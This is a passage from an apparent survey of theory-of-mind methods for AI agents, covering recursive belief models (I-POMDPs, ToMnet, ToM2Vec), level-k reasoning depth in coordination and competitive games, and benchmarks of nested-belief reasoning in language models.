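B also has to account for what A may have learned. Suppose that during the same hour B put a note from the client in the shared folder, and the note would convince A that the file is final. If B thinks there is an 80% chance that A has read it by now, B should shift 80% of the remaining 0.25, which raises the probability that A believes the file is final to 0.95. In general, B has to run A's belief update inside each model of A, once for each thing A might have observed. If those models contain models of B, B has to update the nested models too.

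Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi stop this by building the models from the bottom up. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world. A level-1 agent has beliefs about the world and about level-0 models of its partner. A level-2 agent considers partners up to level 1, and so on. If an agent considers M models at each level, solving its problem at level *l* requires solving on the order of Mˡ ordinary POMDPs, each of which is hard to solve exactly. With ten models, that is about ten POMDPs at level 1 and a thousand at level 3.

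Approximations help with part of this. In *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014) replace the full set of beliefs at each level with a random sample, which takes less computation to track but doesn't reduce the number of possible plans. Another method makes the planning easier, but *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) points out that the beliefs in that method grow exponentially with how far ahead the other agent plans.

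A faster computer wouldn't help if the right model is missing from the list. Suppose there is no note and A has crashed. As the file sits untouched hour after hour, B goes from 75% to 90% to 96% sure that A believes the file is final, because "A has crashed" was never one of the options. This is a small example of the grain-of-truth problem. *Operationalizing Theories of Theory of Mind* (Gurney, Marsella and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar limitation in PsychSim, a social simulation platform whose agents model one another with POMDPs. A PsychSim agent interprets all behaviour as the pursuit of some goal, so it attributes goals even to a partner that acts at random.

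### Using oneself as the model

An agent already has one detailed model of how to make decisions, its own, and can use it to interpret other agents. *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Denton and colleagues, 2018) introduces a method called Self Other-Modeling, in which an agent infers its partner's goal by estimating what its own goal would be if it had acted as the partner did.

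Each agent has a neural network that takes in the state of the game, the agent's own goal and a guess at its partner's goal, and gives a probability for each action. To improve the guess, the agent runs the same network from its partner's position, with the guessed goal where its own goal would normally go. It compares the probabilities with what the partner did, and adjusts the guess to make that action more likely. In most of the experiments, it made ten adjustments per step. It then switches back to its own position and uses the new guess to choose a move.

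In one game used to test Self Other-Modeling, two agents collect coins of three colours on a grid. Each agent has a colour that the other can't see. Coins of either agent's colour raise the reward they share, and coins of the third colour lower it. The Self Other-Modeling agents beat three alternatives, including two whose networks had learned to predict the partner's next action. Those two predicted it correctly about half the time, but picked up as many harmful coins as coins of their partner's colour. Predicting a partner's next action apparently helps little in this game unless the agent also infers the partner's goal. In a competitive game, the Self Other-Modeling agents won roughly 75–80% of the time against the same alternatives.

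The method depends on the partner being similar to the agent. In a third game, one agent has to hold a door open while the other walks through, and an agent could interpret its partner's moves only after it had learned to play both roles. Raileanu and colleagues leave partners that differ from the agent to future work. If a partner in the coin game always took the nearest coin, the agent could explain those moves only as a preference for one of three colours, so it would settle on whichever colour happened to be close by. If that were the harmful colour, the agent would start collecting those coins to help its partner.

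Psychologists have a similar account of how people understand each other, called simulation theory. Gurney and colleagues state that it works only if the simulator makes decisions in roughly the same way as whoever is being simulated. PsychSim relaxes this condition a little, since its agents can attribute different goals and beliefs to others, but they still use their own procedure to work out what follows from them. Language models can also project their own priorities onto others without being designed to, as the models that read Li and colleagues' negotiations did.

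### Learning to predict partners from examples

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, didn't specify in advance how other agents make decisions. They trained a network, the ToMnet, to watch many different agents move around small grid worlds and predict what each would do next. It has three parts:

- The *character net* turns an agent's behaviour in past episodes into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises what sort of agent it is.
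- The *mental state net* does the same for the current episode so far.
- The *prediction net* combines both with the current state of the world and predicts the agent's next action, among other things.

Training on many agents teaches the network what the agents have in common, so its weights act like a Bayesian prior. The embeddings hold what is specific to an individual agent.

In the simplest experiment, Rabinowitz and colleagues used agents that choose among five moves at random, each with its own fixed probabilities. They created different "species" of these agents. Agents in one species nearly always make the same move, while those in another spread their moves much more evenly. After seeing an agent go left once, an ideal observer should put the probability of another left at about 96% if it knows the agent belongs to the predictable species, and at 25% if it knows the agent belongs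 to the erratic one. The ToMnet came close to the ideal predictions for the species it had trained on. But an observer trained only on predictable agents will be far too confident that an erratic agent will repeat its move. Training on a mixture of species helped, because the network then also learned to infer an agent's species.

The ToMnet learned that more capable agents that saw only part of their world could act on false beliefs. *ToMCAT* (2025) extended the design to teams, with one network that predicts several types of teammate from different observers' viewpoints.

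In *TOM2VEC*, the latest version of the idea, Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues (2026) train a language model to predict its partner's reasoning as ten vectors instead of text. They argue that a sentence commits an agent to one guess about its partner, while a vector can keep several possibilities open.

During training, the agent and its partner are both copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The partner writes out its private reasoning about its next move. The training program takes the partner's internal activity at ten points spread across that text, which gives ten target vectors. The agent, which can't see the text, produces ten vectors of its own from what it knows of the situation, and training reduces the difference:

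loss = 1 − (1/10) × Σ cos(predicted vector *k*, target vector *k*)

The sum runs over the ten vectors, and the cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Training doesn't reward the agent for doing well at the task. When the agent later meets a partner whose reasoning is hidden, it first produces its ten vectors, which influence the reasoning and action that follow.

In Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen, Sivakumaran and colleagues compared this with other ways of giving the agent a model of its partner:

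| What the agent does | Average score |
|---|---|
| Acts with no explicit model of its partner | 94.7 |
| Follows a prompt to think about its partner first | 96.4 |
| Writes a summary of its partner's reasoning, after training to do so | 97.6 |
| Produces the ten vectors | 106.7 |
| Receives its partner's actual next action and intention | 117.7 |

So the vectors produced about half the gain that perfect information about the partner would have. Most of the Overcooked comparisons are statistically significant. The evidence from a negotiation task is weaker than the paper suggests. The share of talks that ended in a deal rose from 62% to 71%, which the main text calls a significant improvement, but the tests in the appendix show no significant difference from any of the alternatives. On a test of false beliefs, the trained model scored 88%, up from 74%, but the untrained model did equally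 well when it answered three times and the majority answer was used.

Training needs a partner with the same base model, because the vectors of a different model wouldn't be comparable. The trained agent still scored higher than the untrained one when its partner was GPT-5.4 (by 17 points on average) or Gemma 4 (by 8). Sivakumaran and colleagues take this as a sign that it has learned a general model of how partners reason. A more cautious reading is that the vectors represent what another Qwen3-8B would think in the partner's place, and that this is often close enough to be useful in a kitchen. If so, ToM2Vec has the same weakness as Self Other-Modeling when partners are very different from the agent. Its mistakes would also be harder to catch, because people can't read the vectors as they could a sentence.

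### Writing down a prediction, then acting

A designer who uses a language model can skip the training. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* describes a pipeline in which a program puts the current state into words and a language model predicts the partner's next action. The prediction then becomes part of the prompt the model uses to choose its own action. Anyone can read and check the prediction, but if it's wrong, the error feeds directly into the model's decision.

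Kostka and Chudziak (2026), in *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, tested whether such additions help a team. Three agents supply food, medicine and security respectively to a simulated city of four districts. One district is the depot. The other three each start with a health of 100, use up 10 units of each resource per turn, and lose health when a resource falls below 20. Each agent has seven turns, in which it can move to a neighbouring district or hand over supplies. The team's score is the average health of the three districts at the end.

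Kostka and Chudziak tested teams of agents with a theory-of-mind module, a belief module, both or neither. The theory-of-mind module had each agent write a private note about what its teammates were likely to do. The belief module had each agent write down its own view of the situation. A second program then translated that view into logical statements and used a logic solver to check them for contradictions. If the solver found any, the agent received an explanation and could revise its beliefs, for up to three attempts in all. They ran the tests on five language models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B.

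The modules did not help consistently. GPT-4o scored high in every configuration, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was comparable. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored lowest but improved with the modules. Llama 3.1 8B did best with the theory-of-mind module alone and got worse when the belief module was added. Kostka and Chudziak conclude that weaker models gained the most, but also report that these models often mispredicted their teammates and coordinated worse as a result.

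It's hard to say how large any of these effects are because the paper shows the median scores only as a bar chart, doesn't give the number of trials, and includes no significance tests. All five models are well behind the current ones. The design may explain some of the mixed results. The agents already announced their plans in a shared log, which left less for the theory-of-mind module to predict. And a logic solver can detect only contradictions, so a false belief about a teammate will pass if it is consistent with everything else the agent has written.

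Two other results suggest that the problem isn't limited to these older models. Prompting Qwen3-8B to think about its partner raised its Overcooked score by less than two points, and lowered it by three in the most cramped kitchen. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026), a study of language-model agents that work together in a simulated physical environment, found that teams improved when agents could see structured information about their partner's current state. Explicitly predicting what the partner would do next did not reliably improve results further. Written predictions may be mostly unnecessary when agents can tell each other what they are doing.

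### When the partner has a model of the agent too

In the earlier document example, A was able to end B's wait only because A knew what B believed about A. Not every design can represent a belief like that.

An interactive POMDP lets agent A represent agent B's mistaken model of A, but only from level 2 upwards. At level 1, A models B as having beliefs about the file and treating A as noise. At level 2, A models B as having its own, possibly mistaken, models of A, so A can represent that B expects more edits. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi acknowledge that the chosen depth is still a limit.

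In Self Other-Modeling, an agent runs its own network from its partner's position. One input should be the partner's guess at the agent's goal, but Raileanu and colleagues enter the agent's true goal instead. The imagined partner is therefore always given the goal that the real partner has to infer, so the agent cannot anticipate being misunderstood.

The 2018 network ToMnet observed only agents that were alone in their environments, so none of them was modelling another agent. Rabinowitz and colleagues say that extending it to several agents is simple. A network trained on partners that model it might well learn to predict how that modelling affects their behaviour, but it would have no separate representation of their beliefs about it.

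A language model can write "my partner thinks that I will wait" as easily as "my partner will wait", so a predict-then-act agent can, if instructed to, represent a partner that predicts the agent's own actions. Kostka and Chudziak's module covered only teammates' likely plans and actions. The adaptive agent also includes imagined partners that predict what it will do.

Sivakumaran and colleagues tested this by stopping Overcooked games partway through and asking the agent which of six tasks its partner believed the agent was trying to do. Guessing would be right 16.7% of the time. The untrained model scored 41.7%, and the model with the ten vectors scored 52.3%, the highest of the methods they compared. They treated the partner's answer to the same question as correct, but the partner may not have had any belief about the agent until it was asked.

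## What happens when agents reason about each other to different depths?

An agent that reasons to a fixed depth does well with some partners and badly with others, even when all of them want the same outcome and know the same facts. The number of reasoning steps each agent takes can determine the result.

### Counting the steps

*Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* defines the depths of reasoning, or orders, for two agents that share a reward. Q is the total reward they can expect from situation s, and "argmax" gives the action a that makes Q largest.

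ToM-0: π₀(s) = argmaxₐ Q(s, a)

ToM-k: πₖ(s) = argmaxₐ Q(s, a, b), where b is the action that a ToM-(k−1) partner would choose

A ToM-0 agent treats its partner as part of the situation. A ToM-1 agent works out what a ToM-0 partner would do and chooses the action that goes best with it. A ToM-2 agent does the same for a ToM-1 partner, so it also has to work out what that partner expects of it.

Behavioural economists describe human players with almost the same recursion, which they call level-k reasoning. In their standard guessing game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Level-0 players don't think about the others, and their guesses average 50. A level-1 player expects that average and guesses 33, a level-2 player guesses 22, and in general

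guess at level k = (2/3)ᵏ × 50

The guesses approach 0, the Nash equilibrium, as k grows. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) notes that people's first guesses in the original experiment clustered near 37. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reports that people usually stop at level 1 or 2, even with plenty of time and something to write on.

With only two players, the lower number always wins, so 0 can't lose. *The Influence of Human-inspired Agentic Sophistication in LLM-driven Strategic Reasoners* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) uses data from an experiment on this version, in which only 11.9% of students and 37.7% of experts chose 0. The experimenters had recruited the experts at conferences on decision-making.

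A level-k player assumes that everyone else is exactly one level below, as a ToM-k agent does. Cognitive-hierarchy models let a player believe in a mixture of all the lower levels instead. They usually take the share of players at level k to be

P(k) = e^(−τ) τᵏ / k!

With τ = 1.5, a value that Trencsenyi and colleagues take from earlier guessing games, 22% of players are at level 0 and 33% at level 1. A level-2 player then thinks that 40% of the players below it are at level 0 and 60% at level 1. It expects an average guess of 40 and guesses 27, compared with 22 in the simpler model.

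### Both move, or both wait

Suppose two agents repeatedly choose left or right without communicating. They score 5 points each if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same. Each remembers only the previous round, in which both chose left.

- A ToM-0 agent sees that its partner is on the left, so it moves right.
- A ToM-1 agent expects its partner to move right, so it stays on the left.
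- A ToM-2 agent expects its partner to stay, so it moves right.

Two ToM-0 agents therefore both move right, then both move left, and so on forever. Two ToM-1 agents both stay on the left forever, each waiting for the other to move. A ToM-0 agent and a ToM-1 agent succeed at once, because one moves and the other stays, and then neither has a reason to change.

A ToM-2 agent moves whenever a ToM-0 agent would, so it succeeds with a ToM-1 partner and fails with a ToM-0 partner or another ToM-2. The ToM-1 partner mistakes it for an agent that models no one, but still predicts its move correctly. By the same logic, a ToM-3 agent would stay put and succeed with a ToM-0 partner three levels below it. So in this game an agent can badly misjudge its partner's depth and still succeed, as long as the error doesn't change the predicted move.

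The Adaptive Theory of Mind experiments used agents built on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, and ran every pairing 30 times. A pair counted as aligned if the two agents' reasoning depths differed by exactly one. The agents played the two-option game for 15 rounds, two grid games in which they had to reach their own targets without blocking each other, and a symmetrical version of Overcooked.

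| Task | Aligned pairs | Misaligned pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Two options, memory of one round (points, maximum 75) | 75 | 0 |
| Two options, running count of partner's choices (points, maximum 75) | 75 | 0 to 22 |
| Wider grid (steps, limit 30) | 6 | 23 to 30 |
| Narrower grid (steps, limit 30) | 7 to 8 | 30 |
| Overcooked (steps, limit 100) | 44 to 51 | 84 to 100 |

The 0 and 75 in the first row follow directly from the definitions, so they mainly confirm that the model reasoned as its designers prescribed. The grid and Overcooked results are more informative because coordination there involves many different decisions. Agents that kept a running count sometimes escaped failure by luck. As both agents alternated, the counts of left and right became nearly equal, and a small random difference between their choices could then separate them.

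### Estimating a partner's depth

An agent can avoid these failures if it finds out how deeply its partner reasons. The adaptive agent in the same study simulates three partners, a ToM-0, a ToM-1 and a ToM-2, and uses each to predict the real partner's next action. It chooses which prediction to rely on based on how often each simulated partner has been wrong.

One version of the agent uses Follow-the-Leader, which always relies on the imaginary partner with the fewest errors. The other uses Hedge, which gives each imaginary partner a weight, multiplies that weight by e⁻¹ (about 0.37) after every error, and picks one partner at random with probability proportional to its weight. With partners of fixed depth, both versions scored between 70 and 75 points in the two-option game.

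When two adaptive agents met in that game, the Follow-the-Leader pair scored 0. If ties go to the lowest order, which fits the agents' scores with other partners, the game goes like this:

1. No imaginary partner has made an error yet, so both agents rely on the ToM-0. They expect each other to move, and both stay.
2. Only the ToM-1 predicted that. Both agents now rely on it, expect each other to stay, and both move.
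3. The ToM-1 has now made an error too. All three have one error each, so both agents go back to the ToM-0 and start again.

The agents learn from each other correctly at every step, but they learn the same thing at the same time, so each new estimate is already out of date.

Hedge breaks the symmetry with chance. In the first round, each agent has a two-thirds chance of relying on the ToM-0 or the ToM-2, which both predict a move, so it stays with probability 2/3 and moves with probability 1/3. The probability that the two agents do different things is

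2 × (2/3) × (1/3) = 4/9

If they fail, they draw again with new weights. Once they succeed, all three imaginary partners predict that the real partner will stay where it is, so they keep succeeding. Following the weights through the later rounds gives an average loss of about 1.3 rounds, or a score of roughly 68.5. The Hedge pairs actually scored 68 with a memory of one round and 64 with running counts. They also finished the grid games in 8 to 9 steps, while the Follow-the-Leader pairs needed 21 and 27. In Overcooked, both kinds of pair took about 51 steps, probably because the agents' choices there vary enough to break the symmetry anyway.

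A mismatch in depth matters less when there are several good answers to a partner's move. In a version of the game with three options, where any two different choices score, misaligned pairs with a memory of one round earned between 41 and 66 points, and aligned pairs between 47 and 74. One aligned pairing, a ToM-1 with a ToM-2, did worse than most of the misaligned ones. But this experiment also raised the randomness of the model's output, so it can't separate the effect of the third option from that of the added randomness.

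The adaptive agent also played Overcooked with two partners that weren't language models, a greedy planner and a network trained by reinforcement learning. It mostly classified both as ToM-0, with some weight on ToM-2. The study concludes that neither partner has a genuine theory of mind. That may well be true, but the classification only shows which hypothetical partner best predicted their moves, and ToM-0 and ToM-2 partners often make the same moves.

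### When deeper reasoning pays

Agents that coordinate need compatible depths of reasoning, whereas competitors do best by reasoning exactly one step deeper than their opponent. Suppose two players of rock-paper-scissors have both mostly played rock. A ToM-0 player responds to the other's habit with paper. A ToM-1 player foresees paper and plays scissors, and a ToM-2 player foresees scissors and plays rock. The ToM-1 and ToM-2 players each beat the player one level below them. But the ToM-2 player loses to the ToM-0 player, because paper beats rock. Reasoning at the ToM-0 player's own depth would have been better, since both would have played paper and tied.

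Rock-paper-scissors has only three moves, so a ToM-3 player ends up back at paper, like a ToM-0 player. That alone could make deeper reasoning look useless. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013) tested for this in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?* They simulated agents of different orders in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, two versions with five moves, and a bidding game in which each player can use each of its five tokens only once. In all four games, first-order and second-order agents clearly beat opponents with a more limited theory of mind, while a third order added comparatively little. So the small number of moves in rock-paper-scissors can't fully explain the limited benefit of a third order.

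Second-order reasoning can also help when the agents' interests only partly conflict. De Weerd and colleagues simulated negotiations in *Negotiating with other minds* (2017) and found that first-order reasoning helped little but second-order reasoning helped greatly, because it let agents consider how to communicate their interests. People who negotiated with these agents spontaneously used second-order reasoning when their partner was also capable of it. *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind* (2014) simulated a market in which first-order agents made better trades, and second-order agents did better still by accounting for the offers others might make. Gains again diminished above the second order.

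The results are less uniform for agents that cooperate fully. In *Higher-order theory of mind in Tacit Communication Game*, by de Weerd and colleagues, a sender and a receiver each move a token to a target square on a three-by-three grid. Only the sender knows the targets, and it can communicate only through the path of its own token. If the sender tries a new path and the receiver wrongly goes to square 6, a ToM-0 sender concludes that this path will send the receiver to square 6 again. A ToM-0 receiver concludes the opposite, that the path doesn't mean square 6, and will go somewhere else next time. First-order and second-order agents could establish a code more quickly, but the benefit depended on the agent's role, and in some cases agents cooperated better at lower orders.

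### Can language models adjust their depth?

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared 251 people with 2,099 language-model agents, which were separate runs of GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a DeepSeek model. The researchers collected the models' data between August and October 2025, so all four models are now old.

In one test, people and language models played rock-paper-scissors against programs that reasoned at level 0, 1 or 2, with 40 rounds against each program. Sohail and colleagues renamed the moves J, Q and Z because language models tend to favour some of the usual names over others. GPT-5 outscored people against every opponent. Its scores rose with the opponent's level, while people's fell slightly and DeepSeek's fell sharply. A statistical model fitted to the choices suggested that GPT-5 usually reasoned one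 level above its opponent, which is the right depth. People and DeepSeek reasoned at the right depth against level 0, only partly did so against level 1, and did not against level 2.

The comparison with people is not quite fair, because GPT-5 received a list of the last ten rounds and had no time limit, whereas people had to remember the rounds and choose within three seconds. The evidence about depth is also indirect. Nearly half the rounds gave no clear estimate of what the player believed about its opponent's level, and players who more often matched the right level did not score significantly higher.

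GPT-5 had no such lead in the other test, the inspection game. An employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer was a program that tracked the employee's habits and accounted for how its own choices affected them. Over 150 rounds, people earned an average of 0.545 per round and GPT-5 earned 0.533, not a significant difference. GPT-4.1 shirked almost every time and earned 0.371, but this rose to 0.556 when the prompt told it to predict the employer's choice first. Gemini also earned much more with the prompt even though its predictions were right less than half the time, so better predictions can't fully explain why such prompts helped.

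An experimenter can infer a player's depth from its moves only if each depth leads to a different move. Zhang and Sarkar (2026) show in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* that a negotiation game from earlier research doesn't meet this condition. In that game, a level-1 player claims the items that a level-0 player leaves, and a level-2 player claims the same items as the level-0 player.

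Zhang and Sarkar designed four games to distinguish between levels of reasoning. In one, each of two players requests an amount from 50 to 70 and receives it, plus a bonus of 24 for requesting exactly 2 less than the other player, or 8 for requesting exactly 1 less. A level-0 player requests 70, a level-1 player requests 68, and each further level requests 2 less, down to 50 at level 10.

In tests of four 2026 models at depths up to 10, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro made exactly the right move in 71% to 93% of trials, depending on the game, when told their opponent's level. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 41% to 54% of trials, but was within one level of the right move in at least 91%. Its individual steps were correct, but it took one too few when the target was deeper than level 4. At roughly that depth, the prompts switched from describing the opponent's reasoning to giving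 its level as a number, so Sonnet may have counted the levels differently rather than reached a limit.

The models did far worse when they had to infer the level from 30 of the opponent's past moves. Even when those moves contained little noise, accuracy varied by game, from 80–91% in the game of requests to under 3% in a game about dividing a sum. Some errors came from excessive reasoning. Against a level-0 opponent, the models often identified its move correctly but then went several steps too far. All four models were more accurate in trials where they wrote explicitly about what the opponent expected of them, though writing it may not have caused the improvement.

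Teo, an independent researcher, argues in a working draft that language models don't revise their level of reasoning as a game goes on. He tested Qwen 2.5, an older family of models, in sizes of up to 32 billion parameters, on a ten-round game in which players pay into a shared pot. People's contributions usually fall over the rounds, but the models' contributions stayed flat or rose, and didn't drop in the last round even when it was known to be the last. This is fairly weak evidence of a fixed level, because a model that favours contributing would behave the same way. GPT-5's results also suggest that any such rigidity doesn't extend to all language models.

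### Why no number of confirmations is enough

In theory, agents that exchange messages can reach any finite number of levels of "A knows that B knows". In 1989, the economist Ariel Rubinstein used his electronic mail game to show that even a very large number of levels can lead to different behaviour from common knowledge, in which the levels never end.

Suppose agents A and B each run half of a website. On most days they should keep the old version, but sometimes a new one is ready and both should switch. Each earns 10 if both make the right choice and nothing if both make the wrong one. An agent that switches alone loses 20, and the other gets nothing. Only A can see whether the new version is ready. If it is, A's computer automatically emails B, B's computer automatically confirms, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, and the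 exchange ends when one is lost. Each agent then sees how many messages its own computer has sent and decides whether to switch.

1. If B has received nothing, it is probably an ordinary day, so B doesn't switch.
2. If A's computer has sent one message and received no reply, either the message got lost or the reply did. The first is slightly more likely (50.25%), because a reply can only get lost if the message arrived. In that case B has received nothing and won't switch. Switching would bring A at best 0.4975 × 10 − 0.5025 × 20, or about −5, so A doesn't switch.
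3. If B's computer has sent one reply and heard nothing more, the reply is slightly more likely to have got lost than A's next message. In that case A is in the position described in step 2 and won't switch, so B doesn't either.

The same argument applies after any number of messages. The computers send about a hundred messages on average before one gets lost. By then, both agents know that the new version is ready, know that the other knows, and so on for dozens of levels, but they still don't switch. If it were common knowledge that the new version was ready, there would be no last message to worry about, and they could safely switch together.

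The argument holds in full only for agents that follow it all the way back to step 1. Suppose a level-0 agent switches as soon as it knows that the new version is ready. If A reasons at level 1, it waits for one confirmation, because without it B has probably heard nothing. Agents that reason more deeply wait for more confirmations. If A and B both reason at level 3, A switches once its computer has sent three messages, and B switches once its computer has sent two. That takes only four successful deliveries, so they switch together on about 96% of the days when a new version is ready, whereas perfect reasoners never do.

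## How well do language models follow beliefs about beliefs?

An agent that reasons at level 3 has to track what its partner thinks the agent expects. Researchers usually test whether a language model can follow nested beliefs like this by giving it a short story and asking what one character thinks another believes. The model reads the story from outside, so "Where does Amy think the cake is?" is a first-order question, "Where does Amy think Ben thinks the cake is?" is second-order, and so on.

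### The dispute over false-belief stories

Early in 2023, Michal Kosinski claimed that theory of mind may have emerged spontaneously in language models. In his later tests, GPT-4 solved 75% of a set of false-belief tasks, about as many as six-year-old children do (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025, *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*). *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 1,907 people and found that GPT-4 performed at or above the human level on false beliefs.

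In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) wrote seven stories of about 200 words and had people and language models judge statements about the characters as true or false. GPT-4, tested in January 2024, matched adults overall and beat them on "sixth-order" statements. These statements nest only three or four beliefs, because the count includes the reader's own mind and every mental state in the sentence. The human score came from the majority verdict on each statement, which is probably harder to match than a typical individual's score.

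Ullman (2023) replied to Kosinski's first claim within weeks in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. In one standard story, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". A character who can't see inside will expect chocolate, but if the bag is transparent, the label shouldn't fool anyone. Ullman found that small changes like this made models fail where they had previously succeeded. A model that still answers "chocolate" may just be repeating the usual plot. Shapira et al. (2024) also found that models' social reasoning was brittle under adversarial tests.

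The review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), however, describes later work that traced many of these errors to a poor grasp of the situation, which means they don't necessarily reflect a problem with reasoning about beliefs. For example, a model that fails to infer that people can see into a transparent bag will get the character's belief wrong for that reason alone.

### How many events does a question depend on?

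You and colleagues raise a different objection, that the number of nested beliefs in a question can exaggerate how much reasoning it needs. This applies even when a model answers correctly for good reasons. They give the example of the question "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" If all four people watched the cake's last move, and all know that the others were watching, that one event is enough to answer the question, because the answer is where the cake went.

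The same question is harder if people leave one at a time. Suppose all four see the cake on the table. Dan leaves, and Carol puts the cake in the fridge. Carol leaves, and Ben moves it to the oven. Ben leaves, and Amy moves it to the cupboard.

| Question | Answer | Event that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Where does Amy think the cake is? | Cupboard | Amy's move |
| Where does Amy think Ben thinks it is? | Oven | Ben's move |
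| Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks it is? | Fridge | Carol's move |
| Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks it is? | Table | Everyone seeing it on the table |

You and colleagues define a question's *effective order* by building it up one person at a time, as in the table, and finding the latest event that settles each version. If a question names k people and sⱼ is the event that settles the version with the first j of them, then

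effective order = the number of different events among s₁, s₂, …, sₖ

The effective order is 4 here and 1 when everyone watches the last move. A question has *full* effective order if its effective order equals k.

Even then, a reader that ignores Amy, Ben and Carol will get the last question right, because Dan himself also thinks the cake is on the table. This shortcut fails if Dan secretly watched everything through a window. He then knows the cake is in the cupboard, but the correct answer is still the table.

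You et al. checked the most deeply nested questions in three widely used benchmarks. Only 36.2% of ToMi's second-order questions, 6.6% of ExploreToM's second-order location questions, and 2.5% (three of 120) of Hi-ToM's fourth-order questions had full effective order. Hi-ToM's fourth-order questions had an average effective order of about 2. For 85% of these questions, the correct answer also matched either the answer to a shorter version of the question or the object's actual final location.

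Several features of the stories reduce the number of belief levels a reader must track. In Hi-ToM, the most common was that an extra character saw the same event as the one before. In ToMi and ExploreToM, it was that nobody moved the object while a character was out of the room. In some Hi-ToM stories, a single remark settled several levels of belief. Street and colleagues' stories have similar problems. No statement above their third level had full effective order, and many of the deeper true statements repeated a nested belief that the story had already spelled out. GPT-4's adult-level score and the adults' own scores are therefore weak evidence of how well either follows deeply nested beliefs.

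### Scores when every level counts

To test deeper reasoning, You and colleagues built HOPTOM, a benchmark of 100 sets of events, each written both as a story and as a dialogue. Every text comes with five questions of full effective order, one at each order from first to fifth. The models have to answer in their own words. Four models answered the questions in September 2026 without a request for extended thinking:

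| Correct answers (%) | 1st order | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0 | 49.0 | 32.5 | 14.5 | 14.0 |
| Average | 73.5 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 20.0 | 21.9 |

The drop at second order matters most for agents that work in pairs, since many ordinary misunderstandings involve only two levels of belief. The small rise from fourth to fifth order probably doesn't reflect better reasoning. The answer to a fifth-order question usually depends on one of the first events in the story, so a model can sometimes get it right by naming an early location.

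These scores are for direct answers. When You and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning on the prose stories, the average over all five orders rose from about 40% to 55%. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each gained about 25 percentage points, but GPT-6 Sol gained less than three. With step-by-step reasoning, the models scored between 58% and 68% at second order. With the models' built-in thinking switched on, the averages at fourth and fifth order were 60.5% and 57.9%. So the 20% in the table understates what models can do when they work through the question.

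The answer format also matters much more for Claude Opus 5.5 than for the other two models. When You and colleagues offered seven answer options, its accuracy on the prose stories, including easier control questions, rose from 34.0% to 92.4%. GPT-6 Sol's rose only from 55.4% to 58.3%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's fell. Options let a model eliminate wrong answers, but that alone can hardly explain such a large gain for one model. Claude's score in the table probably understates what it can work out.

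Another reason for caution is that all the events follow just ten patterns, with different names, places and objects. If one pattern were unusually confusing at a particular order, it would affect a tenth of the questions at that order. This might be why Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash did worse at second order than at third.

You and colleagues also gave three of the stories to 20 people from a Chinese online panel. They answered 33.3% of the full-order questions correctly, with scores of 31.7% at second order and 6.7% at fourth. Unlike the models, they couldn't reread the story while answering, so many of their errors may have been failures of memory. They scored 41.7% on fourth-order control questions, which had easier routes to the answer. The pilot shows that the questions are hard for people who have read the story once, but not that language models follow nested beliefs better than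 people do.

### The right answer to a shallower question

Many wrong answers are correct answers to a shorter version of the question. In the cake story, a model might say "the fridge", which is where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks the cake is. You et al. looked for this pattern in two open models and found it in 75% of Gemma 4 31B's wrong answers and 50% of Qwen3-32B's at fourth order.

They then tested which paragraph of the story each answer depended on by blocking the network's access to one paragraph at a time while it answered. For correct answers, blocking the paragraph that settled the full question typically made the answer over 100,000 times less probable, while blocking a paragraph that settled only a shorter version of the question had little effect. For the shallow wrong answers, blocking the paragraph that settled the shorter question usually had the largest effect, and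 blocking the one that settled the full question had almost none. In those cases, the models had apparently relied on a real event in the story that settled a different question.

Both models answered only about 10% of second-order and higher questions correctly when the story offered no shortcut, as in the version of the cake story with Dan at the window. When a shortcut was available, they answered 64% and 56% correctly.

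### Keeping a record of who saw what

HOPTRACE, the remedy from You and colleagues, splits the work between a language model and an ordinary program. The model reads the story once and turns it into a list of records. Each record contains an event, who witnessed it, who knew that others had witnessed it, and whose own belief changed. In the cake example, one record would show that the cake went into the fridge while Amy, Ben and Carol watched together.

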